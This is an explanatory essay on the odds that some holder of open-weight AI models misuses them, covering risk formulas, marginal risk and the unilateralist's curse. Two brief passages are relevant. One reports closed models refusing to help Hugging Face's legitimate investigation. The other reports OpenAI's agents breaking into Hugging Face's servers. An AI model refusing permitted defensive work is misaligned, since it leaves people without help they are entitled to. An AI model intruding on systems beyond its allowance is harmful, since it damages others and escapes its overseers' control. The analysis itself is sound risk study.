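# The probability that at least one holder misuses open model weights

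## What open weights are and why the number of holders matters

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, and together they determine what the model produces from a given input. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model. Others publish it, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and change it. A model published this way has open weights, and a holder is any person or organisation that has a copy and can run it. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models.

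The number of holders matters because a large enough group will include someone who wants to kill many strangers, even though very few people do. A popular model has a great many holders, and if it could help such a person, its developer has helped someone whom nobody could have identified in advance. This is a serious argument, but people tend to conclude more from it than it supports, because wanting to do harm, trying to do it and succeeding on a catastrophic scale have very different probabilities.

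### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of release that starts with models nobody outside the company can use. It then moves through chat applications, interfaces that let other software send requests, and services that let customers adapt a model without receiving it, before it reaches release of the weights themselves. Most open-weight models are not open source in the usual sense, since their developers keep the training code and data private. The download is the step that matters for misuse, because a restrictive licence does little to stop someone who is planning a crime.

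Developers and users have good reasons to want open weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and publishing the weights lets people without that money study the model, adapt it to a neglected language or run it on confidential data they could not send to a third party. These uses and the risk of misuse both depend on holders being free to do as they like with their copies.

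Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Downloads only roughly indicate the number of holders, since one user may download the same model many times. A hosting site can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can still find the file elsewhere.

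Publication also ends central monitoring. A company that runs its own model can see what customers ask of it and can close their accounts. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). It had disrupted several such cases that year but could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). Monitoring gave the company a reason for suspicion and a chance to act on it. The developer of an open-weight model generally gets neither. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor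 Justin Cappos likens a model to a helper, and an open-weight model to one "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". Researchers lack this information too. Casper and colleagues note how hard it is to track where open models spread and what people do with them, so nobody directly observes the quantities the argument depends on.

Holders can also remove safeguards. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and companies often add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. A holder can switch off the filters. Casper and colleagues conclude that with enough effort someone can also undo the built-in refusals of any open model, and that the realistic aim is therefore to make this difficult. Users sometimes trick closed models into answering dangerous requests too, but the company can then fix the weakness for everyone at once.

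Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it lacks, so some developers try to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues recount that OpenAI also tested versions of gpt-oss that it had altered for harmful use, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. It is still unclear how well such protections withstand real attackers. This uncertainty matters more as open models improve, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

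### The argument from large numbers

The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off a holder who misuses it, the way a company can ban a customer, so it matters a great deal whether any of the holders is dangerous. Suppose that one person in a million would use a capable model to attempt mass murder. If only ten laboratories with a few hundred staff between them had the model, very probably none of those staff would attempt it. Among ten million holders, about ten would be expected to. In general, if each of N holders has the same probability p of committing the act in some period, the expected number who commit it is N times p, and as that number grows, the chance of at least one such act approaches certainty.

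The value of p should be the one for actual holders, who are not a random sample of humanity. It could be higher or lower than the figure for the general population. Most people who download a language model presumably have ordinary work for it, but someone planning an attack has a special reason to prefer a model that nobody monitors.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* sets out a version of the argument that applies to any technology. It begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require kilograms of fissile material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He calls this scenario "easy nukes" and considers how governments might respond. Secrecy fails because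 other scientists make the same discovery. A ban on physics research fails for similar reasons, and confiscating glass and batteries leaves plenty of both in private hands. In his scenario, nihilists, extortionists, people with grievances and people who are just curious destroy one city after another.

Bostrom derives from this case what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability. It exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the actions of a small group make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. This group, the "apocalyptic residual", consists of actors who would destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade, or anything as bad.

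The definition also assumes that the world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably intercept individuals who are preparing a crime, even one that over 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. No institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have the usual wide range of human motives. If any of these conditions changed enough, the conclusion would no longer follow.

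Ease and destructiveness can stand in for each other, and Bostrom marks out the boundary with three scenarios:

| Scenario | What a success requires | What one success does | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | One person with no special ability, one afternoon | Produces a portable thermonuclear weapon | Yes |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people, one year | Produces one bulky bomb of a few kilotons | Perhaps not |
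| Moderately easy "bio-doom" | Five semi-skilled people, one year | Releases an agent that kills billions | Yes |

In the table's biological scenario, a single successful group is enough, so the relevant quantity is the chance that at least one succeeds. One person with one nuclear bomb would destroy a city but not civilisation, and Bostrom's conclusion about nuclear bombs depends on his expectation that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. Many of them, such as extortionists who want money, would not want civilisation to end.

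Bostrom says that the existence of those hundreds "almost follows from the law of large numbers", given a small but appreciable chance that any randomly selected person would have the motive. His argument depends mainly on that chance being appreciable, because a chance can be greater than zero and still be so small that nobody in a given population has the motive. At one in a hundred billion, there would probably be no such person alive on Earth. Bostrom's assumption is easy to accept for blowing up a city, since people have committed mass murder for every motive he lists, but it needs evidence for acts that demand long preparation or certain death.

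Bostrom also explains why the size of the group matters. If only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, a handful of actors with that ability would not be very alarming. But if enough people had it, at least one of them would also have an apocalyptic motive. Publishing weights enlarges the group with access to the model. Whether it also enlarges the group with the means to kill on a large scale depends on how much of the work the model can do, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Bostrom treats it as an open question whether any technology will ever meet his conditions, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none will.

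### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, applied similar reasoning to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that few people so far have had both. A sufficiently capable model could change this by guiding a person of average skill through a technical process over weeks or months and helping when something went wrong. He thinks there may be a large number of malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they gained an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

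He sees a serious risk of a major biological attack, with casualties that could run into the millions, because the risk accumulates across millions of people and a few years. He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes feasible.

Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection to his argument, that people who could carry out such an attack may not choose to. A biological attacker risks infection and cannot easily select victims. The method does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and it may require months of careful work, which most of them may not have the patience for. He replies that motives can change without warning, that ideological terrorists do put in the time (he cites the hijackers of 11 September 2001), and that even an extremely rare motive only has to appear once. These are good reasons not to rely on the absence of motive,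 but they do not establish a rate, since "sooner or later" could mean in three years or in three hundred.

The passage concerns AI that people rent from a company. The company can screen that use, and Amodei reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models. A holder of open weights can remove the filters, so the argument ought to apply more strongly to open models. Amodei drew a milder conclusion in a later post that addressed open models directly. The Free Press Journal's *'Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models'* summarises his view as being that they can pose a somewhat higher risk because they are harder to monitor or restrict and nobody can recall them.

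Most holders are harmless, and some of them are defenders. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made this point in an open letter in July 2026, CBS News reports. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models because leading closed models misclassified its investigation as an attack and refused to help. In his post, Amodei disputes that broad access necessarily favours defenders and thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers. Which side benefits more probably differs by field. Defenders can repair software quickly, but a pathogen spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment have to reach many people.

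### Intent, attempt and catastrophe

Three claims about misuse are easily conflated: that some holder intends serious harm, that some holder attempts it with the model's help, and that some attempt succeeds and causes mass casualties. Evidence of intent is only weak evidence of an attempt, and evidence of many attempts may provide little reason to expect mass casualties.

According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Because the model's output is itself the harm, an offender needs no materials, accomplices or laboratory skill. Intent therefore leads easily to an attempt, and nearly everyone who tries can succeed. Some holders of open models have certainly done so already. The harm to victims is grave, but no number of such cases adds up to a mass-casualty event, and the certainty of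 this misuse is almost no evidence about whether a holder will cause a catastrophe.

Somebody almost certainly wants to carry out a biological attack. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. But serious attempts are much rarer than the desire to do harm. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, suggests in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer is that most people do not want to commit it and are busy.

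Success is rarer still. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni grants for the sake of argument that a model without safeguards would provide technical data and sources of equipment, but he doubts that an angry loner with a high-school education could turn the data into a weapon and disseminate it effectively. This objection is strong if the model only gathers published text, but weaker if it is the patient, interactive guide that Amodei has in mind. Only experiments can show how close existing models come to that.

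The probability that some holder wants to cause mass deaths can be much higher than the probability that one tries or succeeds. As an invented example, suppose that ten of a million holders want to kill thousands of people. In any year, one in twenty such people makes a serious attempt, and one attempt in fifty succeeds. Some holders then certainly have the intent, but on average there is an attempt only once every two years and a catastrophe once a century. With a hundred million holders and the same rates, the average would be fifty attempts and one catastrophe a year. Better models could also increase the risk without any new holders. If they raised the success rate from one in fifty to one in ten, the original million would produce a catastrophe every twenty years on average. A company that discovers such a danger in a closed model can withdraw it, but copies of an open model stay in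 circulation, so the risk continues each year.

Even the true figure for catastrophes would overstate what the release caused. Some of the ten people would have done the same thing with another model or with none. The marginal risk of a release is only the risk that would not exist without it. Bengio and colleagues warn about judging releases one at a time on this basis, because a long series of them can add up to a large increase in risk even if each adds an acceptably small amount.

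## The arithmetic when holders act independently

Suppose that each holder of a model has the same probability p of committing a specified act within a year. The act could be attempting a biological attack, or it could be killing thousands of people with one, and p will be much smaller in the second case. A single holder refrains with probability 1 − p. If holders act independently, so that what one does gives no information about what another will do, the probability that two of them both refrain is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the probability that all N refrain is (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one of them commits the act:

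P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A simpler version is accurate enough here. When p is small, 1 − p is almost equal to e^(−p), where e is a constant of about 2.718. Multiplying N of these terms together gives e^(−Np), so:

P(at least one) ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

This version depends only on the expected count, Λ = Np. A million holders who each have a one-in-a-million probability of misusing the weights therefore pose the same risk as a billion holders who each have a one-in-a-billion probability. If holders' probabilities differ, Λ is their sum, and a few dangerous people can account for almost all of it.

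The table shows the chance of at least one act in a year for two values of p.

| Holders (N) | Chance if p is one in a million | Chance if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 1% |

If a million holders each have a one-in-a-million chance of misusing the weights in a given year, the expected number of acts is one a year, but the chance of at least one act in a year is about 63 per cent. The average is still one because some years have more than one act, while about 37 per cent have none.

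The chance reaches 50 per cent at N ≈ 0.69/p and 95 per cent at N ≈ 3/p. It rises from 5 to 95 per cent as the number of holders grows less than sixtyfold, and p can easily be uncertain by a larger factor than that. In the bottom row of the table, both columns have ten million holders, but the act is either very unlikely or almost certain, depending on p. A large number of holders therefore doesn't show that misuse is likely unless it is large compared with 1/p.

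Adding years raises the probability in the same way as adding holders. Over T years the exponent becomes NpT, so an expected count of 0.01 a year gives a 1 per cent chance in the first year, 9.5 per cent over a decade and 63 per cent over a century. Amodei's "sooner or later" is correct in the sense that, if N and p stay constant, any rate above zero eventually produces the event, after an average wait of 1/(Np) years. N and p probably won't stay constant for long, since people move to newer models and defences change, so a forecast for the next century deserves much less trust than one for the next decade.

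A period without a catastrophe is limited evidence that the rate is low. If the expected number of catastrophes were three a year, the chance of a year without one would still be 5 per cent. One quiet year therefore rules out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only rates above about three a year. Ten quiet years would lower that limit to 0.3 a year, but at that rate the chance of at least one catastrophe in the following ten years would still be 95 per cent. Quiet years are also evidence mostly about the models people had at the time, which were weaker.

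### Splitting p into stages

For a catastrophe, p is the product of four probabilities: that a holder intends mass killing, that a holder with this intent makes an attempt in a given year, that a holder who makes an attempt is competent to carry it through, and that a competent attempt succeeds. Each is conditional on the ones before it, so the third depends on the competence of the people who make attempts, not of holders in general. These people may be more patient than the average holder, or they may be isolated, disorganised and much less able.

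This purely illustrative example assumes ten million holders, one in a million of whom intends to misuse the weights. A tenth of these people make an attempt each year. A tenth of those who try are competent, and a tenth of competent attempts work, so one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

| Stage | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Holders with intent | 10 | 99.995% |
| Attempts | 1 a year | 63% a year |
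| Competent attempts | 0.1 a year | 9.5% a year |
| Catastrophes | 0.01 a year | 1% a year, about 10% over ten years |

A more capable model can change several of these stages at once. If it doubled the competence of people who try, the expected number of catastrophes would double. Better prospects might also persuade more people to try, and if attempts doubled as well, the expected number would quadruple. Removing one obstacle can therefore raise the risk more than a calculation that holds the other stages fixed would suggest. Similarly, a defence that makes success less likely may also discourage attempts.

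Errors in the inputs to this calculation multiply. If each of the four probabilities might be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. In the example, the ten-year risk could then be anywhere from about 0.1 per cent to near certainty. The errors will usually cancel partly, so these extremes are unlikely, but the second digit of such an estimate is still unreliable.

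### From the end of civilisation to nuclear terrorism

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2019) applied this kind of reasoning to the survival of civilisations. He started from the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate how many civilisations elsewhere might be communicating, and which includes a term for how long they last. Sotos argued that a civilisation's lifetime may depend on how many of its members can destroy it.

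In his model, E (our N) is the number of entities, individuals or groups, able to end civilisation, and P (our p) is the probability that a given entity does so in any one year. Civilisation's chance of surviving t years is about e^(−EPt), which falls to one half after roughly 0.7/(EP) years. With 10,000 entities and an annual probability of one in ten million each, the median survival time is about 700 years.

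For a more realistic estimate of E, Sotos used about 180,000 authors listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, as a proxy for people with the relevant ability. If P stays at one in ten million, the median survival time drops to about 39 years. For a median of 10,000 years, P would have to be below one in 2.5 billion. Sotos concluded that human civilisation has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even under assumptions about psychology and society that he considered optimistic.

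He offered this as an explanation of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations in a universe that seems to have room for many. Half of the remaining civilisations disappear in each median survival time, so after 80 of these periods only about one in 10^24 (2^80) remains. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) had already proposed a similar explanation, arguing that every species able to build rockets will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will then destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. For this to happen to every such species, Sotos's EP must be large enough that practically none survives until it has settled other planets. The mere possibility that someone will have a motive does not guarantee that EP is this large.

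Sotos also assumed that every attack succeeds, so his P covers only the decision to attack. If one attack in a hundred succeeded, the median of 39 years would become 3,900. Publishing a biology paper also takes far less capability than ending civilisation, which nobody has done even with the resources of a state. The model shows how hard long-term survival would be if hundreds of thousands of people had this power, but it gives no reason to think that they do.

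Whether an attack can succeed also depends on circumstances at the time. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, easily executed and immensely destructive methods. He concludes that whether they exist depends on circumstances as well as on the laws of physics and the available technology. For example, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. Vaccines and other defences can therefore lower an attack's chance of success, and a model that fixes that chance at 100 per cent leaves out their effect.

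Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, made a much more detailed calculation. He assumed that two terrorist groups in the world wanted a nuclear bomb and had some chance of getting one, and that each had a 30 per cent chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or the material for it. This gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year.

Bunn then distinguished four ways of acquiring the weapon or material. These are the values in his example:

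| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of acquisition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 0.04 |
| Theft with the help of insiders | 30% | 30% | 0.09 |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 0.06 |
| Deliberate transfer by a state | 20% | 5% | 0.01 |

The contributions add up to 0.20, so a group obtains what it needs in one attempt in five. It then has a 40 per cent chance of turning this into a working bomb and a 70 per cent chance of delivering and detonating it. Multiplying 0.20 by 0.4 and 0.7 gives 0.056, the chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear explosion. With 0.6 attempts a year, the annual probability of at least one explosion is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4 per cent, and over ten years it is 29 per cent.

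Bunn's calculation was an example with plausible numbers, and he acknowledged the uncertainty. Informed observers at the time gave ten-year estimates between 1 and 50 per cent. Halving both the chance of acquisition and the chance of building a bomb lowered his result from 29 to 8 per cent. With two groups active, three to six known attempts over fifteen years would suggest an attempt rate of 10 to 20 per cent per group per year, but he judged 30 per cent more suitable to allow for undetected attempts. Using only the known attempts would lower the ten-year risk to between 11 and 21 per cent. A writer on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) called the calculation detailed and plausible, but favoured a probability ten times lower because fissile material is so hard to acquire.

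Even so, the model is useful because anyone who rejects its answer has to say which number is wrong. People can also use it to compare policies. Bunn considered better security, which doesn't require anyone to identify the terrorists first. If it halved the chance of theft, cut successful black-market purchases by 40 per cent and led groups to make a fifth fewer attempts, the ten-year risk would fall to 14 per cent, less than half its original value.

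Some earlier risk models gave every facility with bomb material a fixed probability of theft, so the total risk rose in proportion to the number of facilities. Bunn thought it more realistic to assume that a limited number of groups make a limited number of attempts. Counting copies of an open model raises the same problem. Suppose fifty people in the world would seriously try to use a model for mass murder, and all fifty already have it. Another ten million downloads would add nobody to this group, so N would go up, the average p would go down, and their product would stay the same.

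Multiplying new downloads by an old value of p is therefore reasonable only if the new holders resemble the earlier ones. This may be roughly true when a model first spreads from a few laboratories to the general public. It becomes less plausible later, because a determined attacker has a reason to look for the model early and most late adopters are people who needed a convenient tool. However, wider access could reach people who would never have looked for a model but later develop a grievance. Bunn used the large-numbers argument where it fits, noting that the more employees have access to nuclear material, the greater the chance that one of them is a bad apple.

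### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that of closed models or existing technologies, such as web search.

Mathematically, it is the difference between two probabilities. Let Λ₀ be the expected number of catastrophes a year without the release and Λ₁ the number with it. Over T years:

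Marginal risk = (1 − e^(−Λ₁T)) − (1 − e^(−Λ₀T)) = e^(−Λ₀T) − e^(−Λ₁T)

If the rate of catastrophes is 0.010 a year without the release and 0.013 with it, the ten-year probabilities are 9.5 and 12.2 per cent, so the release adds 2.7 percentage points. Quoting 12.2 per cent as the risk of the release would overstate its effect more than fourfold. The release still raises the rate of catastrophes by 30 per cent, which is a serious effect for a single decision. A release could instead lower the rate if defenders gained more from the model than attackers did.

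The calculation depends on what would have happened otherwise. A developer might reasonably compare the release with offering the same model as a monitored service, or with releasing nothing. Neither alternative is perfectly safe. Lawfare reported in 2026 that a single hacker had used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. Analysts should therefore state which comparison they are using. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, for example, estimates deaths relative to a world in which no sufficiently dangerous model has open weights and closed models have high-quality safeguards. If closed models had weak safeguards, the same release would add less risk.

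OpenAI compared altered versions of gpt-oss with other open and closed models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the altered versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. Such tests compare capabilities, which are only part of marginal risk. A less capable model can still add risk if it reaches people whom the operator of a closed model would have blocked.

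Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse. They adapted the approach from threat modelling in computer security, and the steps correspond fairly closely to the quantities in the formula:

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Role in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would do what, how, and with what resources | Defines the act and the people to whom p applies |
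| Existing risk | How much of this misuse happens without open models | Provides Λ₀ |
| Existing defences | How society already prevents or limits it | Lowers the chance of success in both cases |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | Provides the gap between Λ₁ and Λ₀ |
| Ease of defence | Whether new or improved defences could counter the addition | Shows how far Λ₁ might fall again |
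| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the analysis takes for granted | Gives a range for each rate |

When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but does not by itself show that open models increase the risk. One study had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the internet already provided such information. Their objection applied to the models of early 2024 and to information alone, so it may not hold for a newer model that can help a person correct mistakes.

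They also worked through two cases. In one, software that automatically finds security weaknesses, they judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That finding is now dated because, according to Lawfare, open models were helping expert users find weaknesses faster by 2026, although they could not yet run a complete attack on request.

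The second case was sexual images of real people made without their consent, for which they found a considerable marginal risk. This case also shows a limitation of the "at least one" formula. People had already used a bot on the messaging service Telegram to create more than 100,000 sexualised images of women before the recent open models appeared. The chance that at least one person would do this was already 100 per cent, so no later release could raise it. Yet open models made the abuse much easier for people without technical skill and let them produce images of a particular person. For harms that are already common, the useful measure is the increase in the expected number of cases, Λ₁ − Λ₀, or better still in the number of victims.

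The same thing happens gradually when many releases follow one another. Suppose the rate of catastrophes starts at 0.010 a year and each of ten models adds 0.003. The first model raises the ten-year probability by 2.7 percentage points. When the tenth is released, the background rate already includes the other nine, so the tenth raises the probability by only 2.0 points, although it adds as many expected catastrophes as the first. Together, the ten models raise the ten-year probability from 9.5 to 33 per cent. Bengio and colleagues' warning about judging releases one at a time is especially relevant if each developer treats the previous releases as somebody else's responsibility.

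Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that their framework is enough to determine whether to release a model. It includes no method for weighing the benefits against the added risk, and it covers only dangers people have already identified. It also does not ensure that companies cooperate when a defence depends on several of them, such as when the developer of an image model needs social media platforms to remove abusive pictures.

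### Well-meaning mistakes

Harm does not require malice. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same formula to people who all want to do good. They imagine a team of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of the team think that publishing the discovery is too dangerous. One member disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known even though the others kept quiet.

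In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each of N agents estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that the error is below x. If the action is harmful, an agent takes it only when the error exceeds −V, which has probability p = 1 − F(−V). If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one agent acts is again 1 − (1 − p)^N.

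If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the action to be good. The chance that at least one agent acts is then 50 per cent with four agents and 97 per cent with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even though the agents are not biased towards acting, because the most optimistic agent's judgement determines whether the action is taken.

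A developer who believes that publishing a model's weights will do more good than harm could be in this position. So could a holder who shares a version without refusals because researchers might find it useful. N is small because only a few companies can train a leading model, but honest misjudgement is far more common than a wish to commit mass murder. In the worked example, p is about 0.16, which is 160,000 times one in a million. If releasing a certain model were harmful and a dozen developers could do it, there would be little protection in eleven of them holding back. The curse does not imply that any particular release is harmful, though. When an action is beneficial, having many agents who can take it makes it more likely that somebody will.

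Well-meaning agents can correct for the problem. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each agent becomes less willing to act alone. One method is to require a larger expected benefit before acting. If the true value is equally likely to be positive or negative, and both it and the errors in the agents' estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, two agents should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four agents only on estimates above 1. Agents can also share their information or vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year could agree on safety guidelines. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the curse afflicts agents who fail to allow for it, and is not a defect of independent action as such. None of these remedies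 helps with a misuser, who is not trying to estimate the common good.

Critics also question whether acting alone has usually been harmful. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that their principle might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good.

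This objection is a good reason not to require unanimous agreement for every controversial decision. It is weaker for irreversible decisions, where Bostrom and colleagues consider the curse more serious. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so before him. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

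## What changes when holders are not independent

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N multiplies the probabilities that each holder refrains, which is correct only if the holders act independently and we know p. Real holders react to the same events, join the same movements and face the same obstacles, and nobody knows p. Some kinds of dependence leave the expected number of attacks unchanged but cluster them, so the chance of at least one attack falls. Others change the expected number, and a capable model could greatly increase that number even if nobody's intentions changed.

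### When nobody knows p

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an open model is good enough to guide untrained people through a biological attack. If it is, each holder's probability p of carrying out an attack in a given year is one in 10,000. If it isn't, p is zero for every holder. These numbers are invented, and the higher value of p is deliberately extreme.

The average value of p is one in a million, so a million holders would carry out one attack a year on average. If p were known to be one in a million, the chance of at least one attack would be 63 per cent. Here it is only 1 per cent, because there is a 99 per cent chance of no attacks and a 1 per cent chance of about a hundred.

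| Holders | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one, if p is known | Chance of at least one, if p is shared and unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 1% |

As the number of holders, N, grows, the chance of at least one attack approaches the probability that p is greater than zero. This chance is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the possible values of p. As N grows, the expression approaches 1 for any p above zero but stays at 0 for p = 0. A large number of holders therefore makes an attack practically certain only if we are certain that p is above zero.

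Dependence between holders matters much more for catastrophes than for intent, where p is almost certainly above zero. An attacker's chance of causing a catastrophe depends on facts that are the same for every holder, such as whether the model contains enough knowledge and whether existing vaccines would stop the pathogen. If these facts work against one attacker, they probably work against all of them.

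Few people would say that p might be exactly zero, so a smoother description of the uncertainty is often more realistic. Suppose that the expected count follows a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers, with an average of Λ and a shape parameter k. Its standard deviation is Λ/√k, so a smaller k means greater uncertainty. Averaging the chance of at least one attack over this distribution gives:

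P(at least one) = 1 − (1 + Λ/k)^(−k)

When k is very large, this becomes the familiar 1 − e^(−Λ). The table shows how much the answer changes when k is small.

| Average expected count (Λ) | p known | k = 1 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 21% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 91% | 37% | 6.7% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 8.8% |

With k = 0.1, the median of p is about 170 times lower than its average. This represents the belief that the risk is probably tiny but might be very large. Since p is always above zero under a gamma distribution, the chance of at least one attack still approaches 100 per cent as the number of holders grows, but extremely slowly. To reach 95 per cent, the expected number of attacks, averaged over p, would have to be about a trillion, compared with three when p is known.

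*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) makes the same correction to estimates of the number of alien civilisations. In its toy example, nine conditions for intelligent life each have a probability of 0.1, so one star in a billion meets them all. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10^44. If each probability is instead given a range of possible values, an empty galaxy becomes quite plausible. This leaves less of a paradox for Sotos's model of self-destruction to explain.

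Shared uncertainty also makes experience more informative. With Λ = 1 and k = 0.1, one year without an attack lowers the expected count for the next year from 1 to 0.09, and ten such years lower it to 0.01. One attack in the first year leaves the expected count at 1. If p were known, neither outcome would change the estimate. However, a more capable new model makes much of this evidence obsolete.

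A lower chance of at least one attack doesn't necessarily mean less expected harm. In the first example, the average is still one attack a year, and a 1 per cent chance of a hundred attacks may be harder to prepare for than one attack every year. Shared uncertainty reduces expected harm only if later attacks add little harm beyond the first, as they would if one attack could end civilisation.

### When p differs between holders

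In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos assumed that every entity able to end civilisation has the same annual probability P of doing so. He remarked that civilisation would be less likely to survive if P instead followed a distribution with the same average, so his bleak results were a best case. This is true only in some situations.

Let P be an entity's chance of ending civilisation in a given year. For a fixed set of entities with a known average P, civilisation is most likely to survive when every entity has the same P, because a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. If ten entities each have a P of 0.1, civilisation has a 0.9^10 chance of surviving the year, or 35 per cent. If one has a P of 1 and the rest have a P of 0, the average is the same but survival is impossible. Sotos gives a similar example, of someone who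 acquires the technology specifically to end civilisation.

When every P is small, however, the effect is negligible. In Sotos's example, 10,000 entities have an average P of one in ten million, so their P values sum to only 0.001. Even if one entity had that entire total, the annual chance of survival would still be 99.9 per cent.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) counts an entity with three times the normal P as three normal entities, which is accurate as long as no P is much larger than 0.1. The paper also considers the 2,755 people and families who had at least a billion dollars. If each had a one-in-a-million annual chance of creating a civilisation-ending plague, the median survival time would be 251 years. If one of them instead had a 15 per cent chance, it would fall to 4.2 years. Almost all of this fall comes from the increase in the sum of their chances,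 because the median would still be only about 4.5 years if the 2,755 shared the new sum equally.

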